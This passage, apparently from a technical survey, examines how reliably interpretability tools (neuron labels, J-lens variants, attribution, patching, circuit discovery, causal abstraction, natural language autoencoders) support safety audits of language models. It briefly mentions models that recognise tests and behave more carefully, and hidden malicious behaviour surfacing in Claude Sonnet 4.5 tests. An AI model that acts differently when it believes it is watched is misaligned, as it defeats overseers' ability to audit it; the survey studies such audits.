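A separate objection is that the choice of text determines how interpretable a neuron looks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's results are based on and suggests harder tests: gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings that make models malfunction, and invented patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. The reason for studying a model's insides was to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on ordinary text may not hold.

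The post has no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such text. The objection is still serious for audits. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that descriptions of BERT's coordinates changed with the collection of text, and inputs that produce a dangerous behaviour are likely to be rare in any general collection. An auditor can partly address the objection by checking a neuron's description on prompts from the situation the audit is about, but those prompts will also miss any trigger that nobody has thought of.

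### Circuits made of neurons

Labels aside, researchers had a practical reason to prefer latents, since circuits built from them were much smaller than those built from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced most of this difference to how others had compared the two.

The researchers used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B as their test. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers scored each unit for its influence on that preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fixed all the others at their average values. The fewer units they needed to preserve the preference, the sparser the circuit.

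Earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of the MLP's output, the sum *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …, as a unit. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations *aᵢ*, before the model combines them into that sum. The distinction matters because the model applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately but not to each coordinate of the sum, so there is more reason to expect a single neuron to represent something in particular. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

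Latents still had a small advantage after that, but it disappeared when the researchers replaced the usual attribution method, Integrated Gradients, with one called RelP. Integrated Gradients averages a unit's estimated effect over several steps between two inputs and is known to be noisy in deep models. RelP treats certain non-linear parts of the network as fixed while it works backwards from the output. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

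The sentences came from simple templates, so the result doesn't show that a circuit for deception would be as small. But the model stayed the same and only the measurements changed. Researchers had believed that neuron circuits were hopelessly large because of which numbers they counted as neurons and how they scored them.

### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons are based on what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, though it looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs. An automatic description of when the neuron fires had not mentioned the name.

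Researchers found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. To get this figure, they had to put output vectors into words, which they did with an instrument that was only a few months old.

### The J-lens

An Anthropic team introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It turns a vector from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words. Suppose somebody nudges the activation *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation, at that position and at later ones. For a small nudge the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of rates of change, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

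*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

The method reads a vector by multiplying it by *J*ℓ, rescaling the result to a standard length, and comparing it with the vectors *u* that the model uses to score each possible next token. In effect, this one matrix stands in for all the later layers. An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out the matrix and so assumes that middle layers already use the final layer's coordinates.

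The lens averages over prompts because a vector's effect in a single prompt mixes what the vector generally makes the model more likely to output with how that prompt uses it, and averaging should leave only the first. But averaging can also cancel real effects. Suppose a later neuron computes the product *xy*, where *y* is 1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half. The effect of *x* on the product is *y*, which averages to zero, so the lens would give *x* no weight even though the neuron's output depends on it in every context.

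The rescaling also limits the lens in another way. It removes a vector's length, so the lens gives the same words for *v*, 2*v* and 10*v*. Yet Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that steers common language models towards four different tasks at four strengths. Hewitt built the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that neurons behave this way. If a neuron did, a lens reading of its output vector would reveal at most one of its functions.

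The Anthropic team names other limits. The lens has words only for single-token concepts, its readings in the first third of the model are mostly noise, and most of the model's features lie outside the space it covers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the hope is that this space approximates the one the model works in, but the two aren't the same.

The lens's findings can still be valuable. In safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readings when the output showed no suspicion, and deleting those representations could bring out previously hidden malicious behaviour. The coding company's auditor wants this kind of result, and it doesn't rest on the lens alone, because deleting the representations changed what the model did.

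Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1 per cent is harder to support in this way, because a neuron counts as adding two unrelated concepts only if the lens can translate both into words. The researchers also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is some evidence that the readings are about the model. But a second concept would not have shown up if there was no single word for it or if its effects cancelled on average.

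### Readings that change with the lens

When the J-lens produces nonsense in the early layers, either the model has nothing there that could be put into words or the lens is failing. *R-lens* (2026) supports the second explanation. It keeps the J-lens but changes the backward calculation, using rules from RelP, the method that had helped Arora and colleagues. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. On the word "Verona", the new lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranked "Italy" in the top thousand.

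A lens can produce more readable output without being more accurate, so the researchers deleted the directions each lens assigned to the intermediate answer ("Japan", for instance) and measured how many of 30 such questions the model then got wrong. In nearly all the models, deleting the R-lens directions caused more wrong answers than deleting the J-lens directions. In the smallest models, though, the R-lens was no better than the J-lens at finding the intermediate words.

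In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in *Circuits Updates*, reported another fault, which is that very noisy gradients from some positions in the text corrupt the average. Their *J++ lens* sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and combines the matrices using learned weights whose main effect is to discard the clusters with poor readings. It also filters out words that seem spurious. The lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. These repairs are sensible, but each removes readings that made little sense, so a clean reading from the repaired lens is weaker evidence that the model itself is clean.

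*J-Lens*, an attempt to reproduce the method on GPT-2, found that the method did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The researchers fitted it on 30 sequences, and then on 150, instead of the original thousand. GPT-2 is also small and old, so the failure may mean only that the method doesn't suit such models. There are now so many variants that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) provides a family tree.

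An auditor using the J-lens could have reported that the model did not represent Italy when processing "Verona". A better lens, applied to the same model, showed that it did. Better instruments can correct such errors, but they can't show that what they still fail to find is really absent.

### Superposition in the stream

Cammarata's argument is about neurons, but probes and most of the autoencoders described so far read the residual stream, which could differ. Linsefors (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) believes that typical models use something like superposition in the stream but not in their MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more, that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. Linsefors adds that a Goodfire method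 for decomposing a model's weights found fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

One toy model appeared to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, more than that number should allow. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the model's success to an unintended feature of its design, which mixed the inputs together in the answers it was trained to give. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage vanished. The result removes one apparent example of computation in superposition, but it does not show that no network computes this way.

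Other researchers still assume superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic and argue that even a perfect list of features would leave a model's weights tangled. They published in August, two months before Cammarata's essay, so they weren't replying to it, but their argument also applies to clean neurons. If an early neuron adds *w* to the stream and a later one reads the stream with weights *r*, their connection has strength *r*·*w*. A model has more neurons than its stream has dimensions, so many of these products will differ from zero just because the vectors can't all be orthogonal. Two neurons that are never active together can therefore have a strong connection that does nothing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens. An auditor who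 reads a circuit off the weights has to separate the working connections from the accidental ones, even if every neuron is clean.

### The models, the tools and the theory

Three years ago, experts thought almost no neurons could be read, and now some think nearly all can. Both the models and the tools changed in that time. The low ratings of 2023 came from older and smaller networks, and the retrained InceptionV1 shows that architecture alone can make neurons readable. The effect of the tools can be seen separately in Llama 3.1 8B, where Arora and colleagues changed only the measurements, and Shone and Dunlap found "John" in a neuron whose existing description had missed it.

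The theory changed too, in that researchers now apply a different standard. Someone who expected superposition would take a neuron that responds to "iy" and to "do it yourself" as evidence of arbitrary packing, while someone who expects neurons to grow would see one job with an offshoot. Hanson's two microbiologists disagreed about their stained cell in much the same way, except that Cammarata has held both views. Rescoring the 2023 neurons with 2026 tools on the original scale would show how much of the improvement is due to the new standard.

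Researchers chose autoencoders because of the theory of superposition, but the success of autoencoders can't confirm that theory. Autoencoders find interpretable directions even without superposition, as Barez and colleagues noted.

An auditor who goes back to neurons no longer has to assume that a learned dictionary matches the model. Neurons have already helped with audits of models that researchers trained to misbehave. But switching off one neuron that responds to tests would be no more conclusive than setting latent 4,112 to zero was. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the other neurons that respond to tests may be enough to keep the coding model careful.

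## Whether attributions and circuits are faithful

Even interventions, which seem to be the part of an audit that depends least on theory, need theory to yield an explanation. The auditor changes something inside the model and sees what happens. But a client wants a *faithful* explanation, one that describes what the network really does and isn't merely plausible or good at predicting outputs, so the auditor also has to decide what makes a part of the network responsible for an output. The standard methods rest on different answers to that question.

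### Two inputs that are each enough

Consider a tiny network with two inputs and the output

*y* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The output is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose both are 1 and an auditor wants to know how much each contributed.

*Gradient attribution* uses the slope of the output with respect to each input, ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, at the current values. At (1, 1), a small change to either input leaves the maximum at 0 and the output at 1, so both slopes are 0.

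*Ablation* removes one input and measures how far the output falls. For *x*₁ the fall is *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and for *x*₂ it is also 0.

*Integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline *b* to the actual input *x*:

score of *xᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) d*t*

The line from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points (*t*, *t*). The output rises as 2*t* until *t* = ½ and then stays at 1. The slope with respect to each input is therefore 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each input scores ½.

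*Restoration* starts from the baseline and puts back one input at a time. The gain is *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0) = 1 for *x*₁, and the same for *x*₂.

| Method | Score of each input | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Would a slight change to this input change the output? |
| Ablation | 0 | Is this input necessary while the other is present? |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | What share of the total change is due to this input, if both rise together? |
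| Restoration | 1 | Is this input sufficient while the other is absent? |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. They differ because "responsible" can mean necessary, sufficient or entitled to a share, and an auditor who picks a method also picks one of these meanings. The auditor must choose a baseline too. If it were (1, 0), integrated gradients would give both inputs a score of 0, because the output is 1 everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input.

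The auditor of the coding model ablated latent 4,112 by setting it to zero, so a second way of recognising tests could hide the latent's effect, just as *x*₂ hides the effect of *x*₁. The auditor could also test restoration by copying the latent's value from a test prompt into an ordinary one and checking whether the model becomes more careful. Removing latents in pairs would help too, but 100,000 latents make about five billion pairs, and this method would still miss the effect if the model had three ways of recognising tests.

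### Saliency maps and what came after them

Researchers first argued about attribution in image classifiers, where a method scores each pixel and the scores form a picture called a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from plain gradients changed. People had been reading maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that modifies the gradient calculation, as pictures of what the classifier had learned, but these maps stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

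Later critics showed that the result of this check also depends on the images and on how researchers randomise the weights, so failing it doesn't always mean a method is unsound. Researchers still test methods on networks that have learned nothing, though, as Heap and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, summarise the Dead Salmons paper as arguing that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of spurious patterns.

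In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (preprint 2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved limits on attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients has both properties. For a moderately rich class of models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether the output would rise if an input rose slightly.

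The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single input, where completeness fixes the score at *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), whatever the function does near *x*. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, while another's climbs to 2 and is falling when it reaches 1 at the actual input. Both get a score of 1, though a small increase in the input would raise the first output and lower the second. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first, then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. Researchers who study the internals of language models have largely adopted this approach, but they change internal states instead of inputs.

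### Patching and the choice of replacement

If *Y* measures the output, for instance as the model's preference for one answer over another, the effect of patching a component *e* from a prompt *x*′ into a run on *x* is

*Y*(*x*, with *e* set to *e*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*)

Zero ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, and the choice of replacement value can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected the 12 neurons whose removal hurt performance most. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced this preference on rephrased questions and on new ones. An auditor might well have concluded that these neurons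 store knowledge of capitals.

When Yavuz instead patched in the neurons' values from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. These values were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing the neurons had removed a constant signal that the model relies on whichever country the question names. Zeroing tests whether the model needs the neurons to be active, while patching tests whether it needs the information that varies between these prompts. A comparison with random neurons, the usual control, didn't reveal the difference.

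Patching can also replace only part of an activation. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, from prompt A into prompt B, one changes B's activation to

*h*(B) + (*v*·*h*(A) − *v*·*h*(B)) *v*

A common method, distributed alignment search, finds *v* by training it until the patch has the desired effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units with values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output, since the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

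Suppose we now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. Yet the patch never changed the third unit, which normally determines the output. It took the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and used it to activate the second.

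Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give something to somebody, the model names Mary as the recipient, using a signal about which name came first. They trained a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Patching along it removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the entire layer increased that preference by 8 per cent. When they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect shrank to 13.5 per cent. Under the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent (a figure above 100 means the model now prefers the wrong name on average).

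In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions by this definition, and attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction the faithful one. In a real model, they argue, such a rotation would have to mix separate components. Their verdict that a direction is illusory therefore depends partly on treating the model's components as its natural parts.

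Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect will select such parts. At the last state before the output, patching the trained directions had a larger effect than replacing the entire input, by a factor of three in one movie-review example. Training the directions to match the effect of replacing the input, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess in fourteen models. Before crediting a trained direction with a large effect, an auditor should compare it with the effect of patching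 the whole activation, which requires no training.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

An auditor who patches a network's parts one by one needs some idea of where to start. *Attribution graphs*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, offer a hypothesis about the whole chain of steps behind a single answer.

The researchers first build a *replacement model*. They train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input, and replace the MLPs with its latents. For a given prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the MLP's output. The input to each latent is then a weighted sum of the activity of earlier latents, plus contributions from the error terms and tokens. Latent *s* contributes *aₛ* × *w*(*s*→*t*)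 to latent *t*, where *aₛ* is the activity of *s* and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the total weight of all direct paths between them. The graph shows the largest contributions.

The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, latents for Dallas lead to latents for Texas, which join with latents for capitals to activate a group labelled "say Austin". This looks like two-step reasoning, although the graph also has a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin.

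The replacement model outputs "Austin", but this is no evidence for the graph because the error terms guarantee that output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes how well a transcoder reconstructs each layer from how well the replacement model replaces the original as a whole, and asks that a change to the replacement model have the same effect as the corresponding change to the original. Another common measure is the replacement score, the share of influence that flows through latents rather than error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building such graphs, reaches scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence by paths through the replacement model, so a high score can't show that the original works the same way.

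Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas latents and replaced them with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Other substitutions gave the capitals of other places.

The original model produced the answer "Sacramento" with its own weights, so the answer doesn't depend on the replacement model. It is also informative, because a change that merely made words related to California more likely could as easily have produced "Los Angeles", so the model must have combined the new state with the request for a capital. But the transcoder supplied both the directions that the researchers changed and the examples they used to label those directions. They also used the transcoder's latents to measure how much suppressing Texas weakened "say Austin". And the test doesn't show that the graph is complete,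 because the error terms and the causes of the attention patterns remain unexplained.

The two-input network shows how a wrong graph can pass such a test. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ always agree in the data, and somebody builds the replacement *y*′ = *x*₁, which gives the right output every time. Its graph attributes the output entirely to *x*₁, which implies that removing *x*₂ will change nothing, and this is true of the original. Only removing *x*₁ reveals the mistake, because the replacement's output falls to 0 while the original's stays at 1. Interventions on the original do test a graph, but the strength of the test depends on which interventions the researchers try.

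### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation would survive if researchers could try every intervention. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. They asked which simpler logical operations the network uses to compute it, and which neurons perform them.

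They searched in two ways, which correspond to the two main strategies in the field. One was to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran parts of the network with everything else deleted, and found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activity throughout. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, more than 45,000 in all.

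The other strategy starts from a hypothetical algorithm and looks for it in the network. It tests for the algorithm with *interchange interventions*, which copy the values of some neurons from a run on one input into a run on another. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm would give after swapping the corresponding variable. The share of cases that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

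As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

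Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In another exclusive-or network, for which Méloux and colleagues list all the results, a neuron represents "both inputs are 1" under one algorithm and "not both" under another, which just swaps 0 and 1. Other explanations differ in substance. A single algorithm fits that network perfectly with "at least one input is 1" assigned to either of two neurons, so an auditor can't determine from a perfect score which neuron the network uses, or whether it uses both.

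These are toy networks, and exhaustive searches of large models are impossible. Yavuz got closer to realistic conditions by exhaustively testing one small group of neurons at a time. The work started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay. After 18 neurons identified using an attribution graph were removed, Qwen3-32B answered "Simba" to a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Yavuz built similar two-step questions for three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and selected 12 neurons in each case. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12, setting the neurons in each subset to the values they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

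The full group switched the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. But the full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do the job, mostly when the model had been less sure of its answer. Anyone who had found only one of these subsets could have presented it as the circuit for the riddle, with a perfectly good experiment to support it. (Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the model's scores for the two answers and didn't check what text each would produce.)

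Sometimes a task has several circuits because the model itself handles different examples in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually look for one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. Circuits from different versions of one task could overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples. The size of the units also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP layers, stay much the same across the examples of a task, but circuits for other tasks use largely the same components. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

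### Any network, any algorithm

The searches for algorithms described so far looked for each variable in a set of neurons. Few researchers believe networks always store variables this neatly. *Causal abstraction*, the formal theory behind these tests, therefore allows an *alignment map*, a reversible function φ that translates an activation into new coordinates. The researcher translates an activation, swaps the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, translates the result back and lets the network continue. If the network's outputs match the algorithm's under all such swaps, the algorithm counts as a correct abstract description of the network.

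Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
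4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The researchers argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. But they accept that the third can fail in theory.

The result holds because φ can work like a lookup table. Every input produces a distinct activation, so φ can map each activation to the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After the swap, φ has to map back to an activation, and this can be one that produces the output the algorithm requires. There is always room for these extra entries because countably many inputs use only a tiny part of the activation space. The algorithm's logic is then in φ and need not be in the network.

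A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find one, so Sutter and colleagues tried. Their first task was to take four vectors and judge whether the first two match each other exactly when the last two do. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer of a small trained network, which would suggest that the intermediate results are no longer there. With non-linear maps it was nearly perfect at every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent. (One algorithm stayed near 50 per cent whatever the map, probably because the maps were too small to handle it.)

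They then turned to the task with Mary and John, using Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn this task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map had near-perfect accuracy from the beginning. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

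The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly as the model's own performance did and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A linear map can't contain a lookup table, so its success depends more on the network.

The result is therefore a problem for anyone who hoped that interventions would free audits from assumptions about representation. If φ is unrestricted, a successful causal test gives no evidence about the network, because the test would have succeeded anyway. If φ is restricted to linear maps, success is informative, but failure shows that the algorithm is absent only on the assumption that the network would represent the algorithm's variables linearly. The evidence for linearity is good for many features and poor for others, and using a causal test to add to it would be circular. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where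 there is reason to think the features are linear.

### A linear map that cheats

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, reported in *Parasite Features* that linearity isn't a sufficient restriction either. They imagine a test of whether a model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to decide whether the verb should be singular or plural. Gender doesn't affect verb number in English, so no competent model should use it this way.

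Suppose the activation has one coordinate *g* for gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another coordinate *n* for the verb, which is plural when *n* is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The alignment map takes (*g*, *n*) to (*g*, *n* − *g*), which is linear and reversible. It gives (−1, 0) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman". Replacing the first coordinate of "man" with that of "woman" gives (1, 0). Reversing the map adds the first coordinate to the second and gives (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The test seems to show that gender controls the verb, but the map introduced that dependence.

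The researchers proved that a map like this exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs cluster tightly enough along the separating direction. They trained such a map on Pythia-1b and got a strong effect of gender on verbs.

A second example is more worrying, because researchers had considered the feature plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable for carrying the one. If so, patching in that variable's value from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. The trained map produced this change. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model still solved 98.8 per cent of additions, down from 99.1 per cent. The model does not seem to have been using those dimensions to carry, although, as the researchers acknowledge, other parts of it could have compensated for the deletion.

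Rotations, a narrower class of linear maps, produced weaker effects on both tasks, though the team proves that they can also produce false successes under stricter conditions. Restricting the maps further makes a false success less likely but requires more assumptions about how the model stores information. An auditor can reduce the risk by adding other tests, such as deleting the supposed variable and checking whether the model can still do the task.

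### Restrictions and error bars

One response to these results is to look for restrictions justified by more than convenience. A position paper, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes taking them from theories of language, with case studies in phonology (the study of sound systems) and morphology (the study of how words are built). Such theories describe which distinctions a language makes and how they relate, so they can rule out an alignment map in advance, and an experiment can prove the restriction wrong. A linguist would have rejected the link between gender and verb number at once. But this helps auditors only where a developed theory exists, and nobody has a comparable account of how deception or test recognition breaks down into parts. A theory of how people use language also may not describe how a model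 does.

An auditor can also restrict explanations by requiring that they work on new names, wordings and topics. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on sentences with names that hadn't occurred in training, accuracy was low, as one would expect of a lookup table. Such tests catch memorisation, but the linear maps in *Parasite Features* did well on held-out sentences.

A third proposal treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that researchers want to know how important each connection is on average over all prompts of some kind, but have only a sample of those prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact patching effect across prompts was about half its mean.

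Exact patching is slow, so most methods estimate the effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. In the two-input network, this estimate for *x*₁ is 0 using the gradient at (1, 1), 1 using the gradient at (0, 0), and ½ using their average. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of such estimates was often larger than their mean.

The team then redrew the sample of prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the overlap was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts. Changing the method could lower the overlap far more. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, two settings gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.086, although the circuits matched the model's answers about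 equally well. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an average overlap of 0.8 on redrawn samples before anyone calls it stable.

Auditors could adopt this practice now, and a report that gives one circuit without measuring its stability deserves little trust. But a stable result can still be unfaithful. In the two-input network, for example, the gradient at (1, 1) is 0 every time one measures it.

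One can also deny that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues note that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, they may not care whether another explanation would work equally well. That is reasonable for a company that wants to switch a behaviour off, since any circuit that lets it do so will serve. But to conclude that a model is safe after an auditor finds and disables a circuit for sabotage, the company needs to know that no other circuit can do the same thing.

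Rival explanations can sometimes be reconciled. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods had prevented direct comparison, and it fitted both into a more general framework. An auditor who finds two rival circuits before a release deadline will rarely be able to wait for such work, but can at least report both.

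## What tools that describe activations in plain language assume

An auditor who has found a latent or a circuit still has to work out what it means. In May 2026, Anthropic released a tool that seems to remove this step, because it describes any single activation in a few lines of English. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make more cautious claims in the technical account, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool needs no dictionary of latents, so its users don't have to assume that features are directions or that few are active at once, but they do have to make other assumptions.

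### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed form is a passage of English. Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* is given a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes a few short snippets. The *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, predicts the activation from those snippets, without access to the text that the original model was processing.

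If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², with every activation first scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into the right activation. The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

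FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A tool that always predicted this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

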